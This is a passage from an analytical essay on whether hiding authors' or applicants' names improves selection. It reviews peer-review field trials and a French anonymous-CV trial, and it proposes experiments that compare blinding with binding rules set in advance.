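| Students, compared with more senior applicants | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Applicants from institutions outside the top 20 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Female applicants | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Papers with a female principal investigator | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

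The gap between students and senior applicants shrank when reviewers couldn't see who the applicants were, because the senior applicants' average score fell from 6.26 to 5.92 while the students' average stayed at about 5.7. Even this result falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold after adjustment for the four comparisons, and the changes for gender are too imprecise to interpret.

The effect on acceptances was clearer. If the conference had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable senior applicants. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. Blinding made almost no difference to acceptances from lower-ranked institutions at the conference's actual cut-off, which admitted about 60 per cent of papers.

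Five years later, nearly 70 per cent of the papers had at least one citation and about half had been published. Blind scores predicted these outcomes as well as non-blind scores did. The papers that blind reviewers would have selected were about as good on average as those that non-blind reviewers would have selected. Uchida rules out an average difference of more than five citations, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

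Most blind reviewers who tried to guess who the authors were got it wrong, though some may have worked it out. Uchida found similar effects on scores after excluding the 17 per cent of papers that were already online.

Another trial, by Timothy Pleskac and three colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about quality. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) summarises the study, which appeared in *Management Science*. It covered 530 submissions to an academic conference and more than 100 reviewers, half of whom saw the authors' names. At least three reviewers from each group assessed every paper. Reviewers who saw names gave higher scores to papers with senior coauthors, and lower scores to Asian first authors than to white ones. Male first authors did slightly better under both systems, and their advantage was somewhat larger when reviewers couldn't see names.

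Both kinds of score predicted later publication about equally well, but neither predicted it strongly. Among accepted papers, neither the authors' characteristics nor the type of review consistently predicted how good the talk was. Pleskac and his colleagues found no strong evidence that knowing more about the authors would improve peer review.

The two systems agreed on only 40 per cent of the top submissions, but this doesn't mean that names changed most of the decisions, because reviewers disagree a great deal even when they have the same information. In Uchida's trial, the scores of two reviewers who both saw the names correlated at only 0.26. If average scores follow a normal distribution, two separate pairs of such reviewers, each pair choosing the better half of the papers, would agree on about 64 per cent of their choices, compared with 50 per cent if they chose at random. Pleskac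 was most surprised by this noise, and suggests choosing among the top submissions by lottery.

### Why equal quality doesn't mean that names are useless

A trial that compares blind reviewers with reviewers who see names and judge freely estimates the gain from blinding, $V_{\text{fixed}} - V_{\text{look}}$, but not the collateral loss, $V_{\text{policy}} - V_{\text{fixed}}$. Suppose papers chosen under either system have an average quality of 100. Names may carry no useful information, in which case even the best rule for using them would yield 100. Alternatively, names may help reviewers in some cases and mislead them in others, so that a good rule would yield 104. In that second case, blinding would have a collateral loss of 4, although it does no worse than free judgement.

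Uchida's second experiment, at the same conference in 2024, suggests that reviewers do misuse names in some cases. Reviewers predicted each paper's citations and publication, how engaging the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would benefit from an acceptance. Combining these predictions with the earlier scores, Uchida attributes most of the gap between students and senior applicants to the expected quality of the talk and, to a lesser extent, the expected benefits to the author and the conference. Mistaken beliefs about the papers account for some of the rest. Neither explains much of the gap between institutions, which may come from a plain preference for prestigious ones.

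If reviewers are right that senior researchers give better talks, hiding names loses some talk quality, which citations don't measure. Pleskac and his colleagues make this less worrying, because they found that authors' characteristics didn't consistently predict the quality of talks, but they studied a different conference.

Citations and publication are also imperfect measures of a paper's quality. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and notes that none could measure true scientific quality. If journal referees favour the same well-known authors as conference reviewers do, later publication will make the reviewers who saw names look more accurate than they were. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good papers. That leaves little room to improve the ranking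 by changing what reviewers see.

In Taylor and Yildirim's model, blind review can make authors work harder. Neither trial tested this benefit, because every paper went both to reviewers who saw the authors' names and to reviewers who didn't, so authors faced the same mixture whatever they wrote. This design isolates the effect of names on reviewers' judgement, but it can't show how authors would respond if a conference switched completely to blind review.

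### When a name supplies context

Names may also help the people blinding is meant to protect. Pleskac and his colleagues warn that blind reviewers can't consider whether a submission comes from an under-represented group.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found a related problem in a French trial of anonymous CVs. The public employment service invited firms to take part, then randomly gave the volunteers CVs with or without names. Firms that received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One explanation is that employers who could see that a candidate belonged to a minority made allowances for weak points in the CV.

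An invented example shows how this could happen. An employer interviews anyone who is at least 40 per cent likely to be suitable. Among applicants with a long unemployment gap, 50 per cent of minority candidates are suitable, because discrimination has kept good people out of work, but only 30 per cent of the others are. When the employer sees names, she interviews the minority candidates with a gap. Once the names are removed, she can't tell the groups apart. If a fifth of the applicants with a gap belong to the minority, 34 per cent of all applicants with a gap are suitable, so she interviews none of them.

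The result depends on which firms volunteered. An employer who would reject minority candidates on seeing their names has little reason to join such a trial, yet hiding names would help those candidates most at her firm. The French firms may already have been unusually well disposed towards minority candidates, so we can't infer from the trial what would happen if the law required every firm to use anonymous CVs.

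An employer who could commit to a policy would do better than under either system. She could keep the names, make allowances for a gap where the evidence supports it, and commit to not counting a minority name against anyone.

### The missing third group

None of these experiments includes a predictor like the one in the coin case. Player A in the bargaining game responds to a visible refusal to look, not to a forecast of what B would do after each possible demand. In the field trials, organisers usually make the decision to hide names from reviewers, so we can't learn from the reviewers' behaviour whether people recognise when they would do better not to see something.

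The largest gap in these experiments is that they lack a group whose members see the information but must follow a rule set in advance. Some laboratory work has come close. Bates White's *Evidence Games* describes an experiment by Elif Osun and a coauthor in which one person decides how much to pay another, who may disclose or withhold evidence of his performance but can't invent any. The first person wants the pay to match the true performance. In the version with commitment, she sets the pay for every possible disclosure, and for no disclosure, before she receives any evidence. Adding a group that must set the pay without seeing any evidence would let researchers compare commitment with blinding directly.

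A small version of the coin case could make the same comparison. The experimenter would randomly assign participants to look at the coin and then decide, to act without seeing it, or to write a binding rule before the toss for a computer to carry out. Another participant, paid for accuracy, would forecast whether each person would sign on tails, knowing that person's group and, in the third group, the rule. Signing on tails would cost the person 1 dollar. If the coin landed heads, she would earn 5 dollars if the forecaster had predicted that she would sign on tails. Each side bet would pay 50 cents for naming the coin correctly, with the results announced only at the end.

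If the forecasts are accurate, people who look refuse to sign on tails, and people in the other groups choose well, the average earnings in dollars would be:

| Side bets | Look, then decide | Act without looking | Follow a binding rule | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The collateral loss should rise by 25 cents with each extra side bet, while the advantage of the binding rule over looking should stay at 2 dollars. Participants will probably depart from this pattern. Some who look may sign even when they see tails, just as some bargainers turned down greedy demands against their own interest. These participants would need neither blinding nor a binding rule. Some who can't see the coin may reason like a causal agent and refuse to sign because the forecast already exists.

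Such mistakes affect the measurement. The difference in average earnings between the group with rules and the blind group is

$$L - s_{\text{rule}} + s_{\text{blind}},$$

where $s_{\text{rule}}$ is how far the average chosen rule falls short of the best policy, and $s_{\text{blind}}$ is how far the blind group's average choice falls short of the best fixed action. Poor rules make the collateral loss look too small, and poor blind choices make it look too large. The experimenter could estimate both errors by assigning the best rule to some participants and the best fixed action to others.

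A conference could run the comparison with reviewers who see authors' names but follow a published rule. They might score each paper before seeing the names, then apply a fixed adjustment based on how well names had predicted quality in earlier years. If every paper went through all three systems, the trial would measure only the effect on which papers are selected. To measure the effect on authors' effort as well, the organisers would have to assign each subfield or year to a single system and tell authors which one before they started writing.

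Such a trial would need about 1,570 papers in each of two separate groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Uchida's conference received 657 papers in total. Scoring the same papers under every system would usually reduce the number needed.

Existing records could provide a cheaper first estimate. Researchers could use half of the papers in a trial like Uchida's to find the rule that best predicts later citations from blind scores and authors' characteristics. They could then apply the rule to the other half and compare the papers it selects with those selected on blind scores alone. The difference in citations would estimate the collateral loss, excluding any change in authors' effort. However, a rule that maximises citations might favour prestigious institutions, and the conference may have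 hidden names to prevent that. The organisers would therefore have to decide how much they value fairness before they could say what they had lost by blinding.
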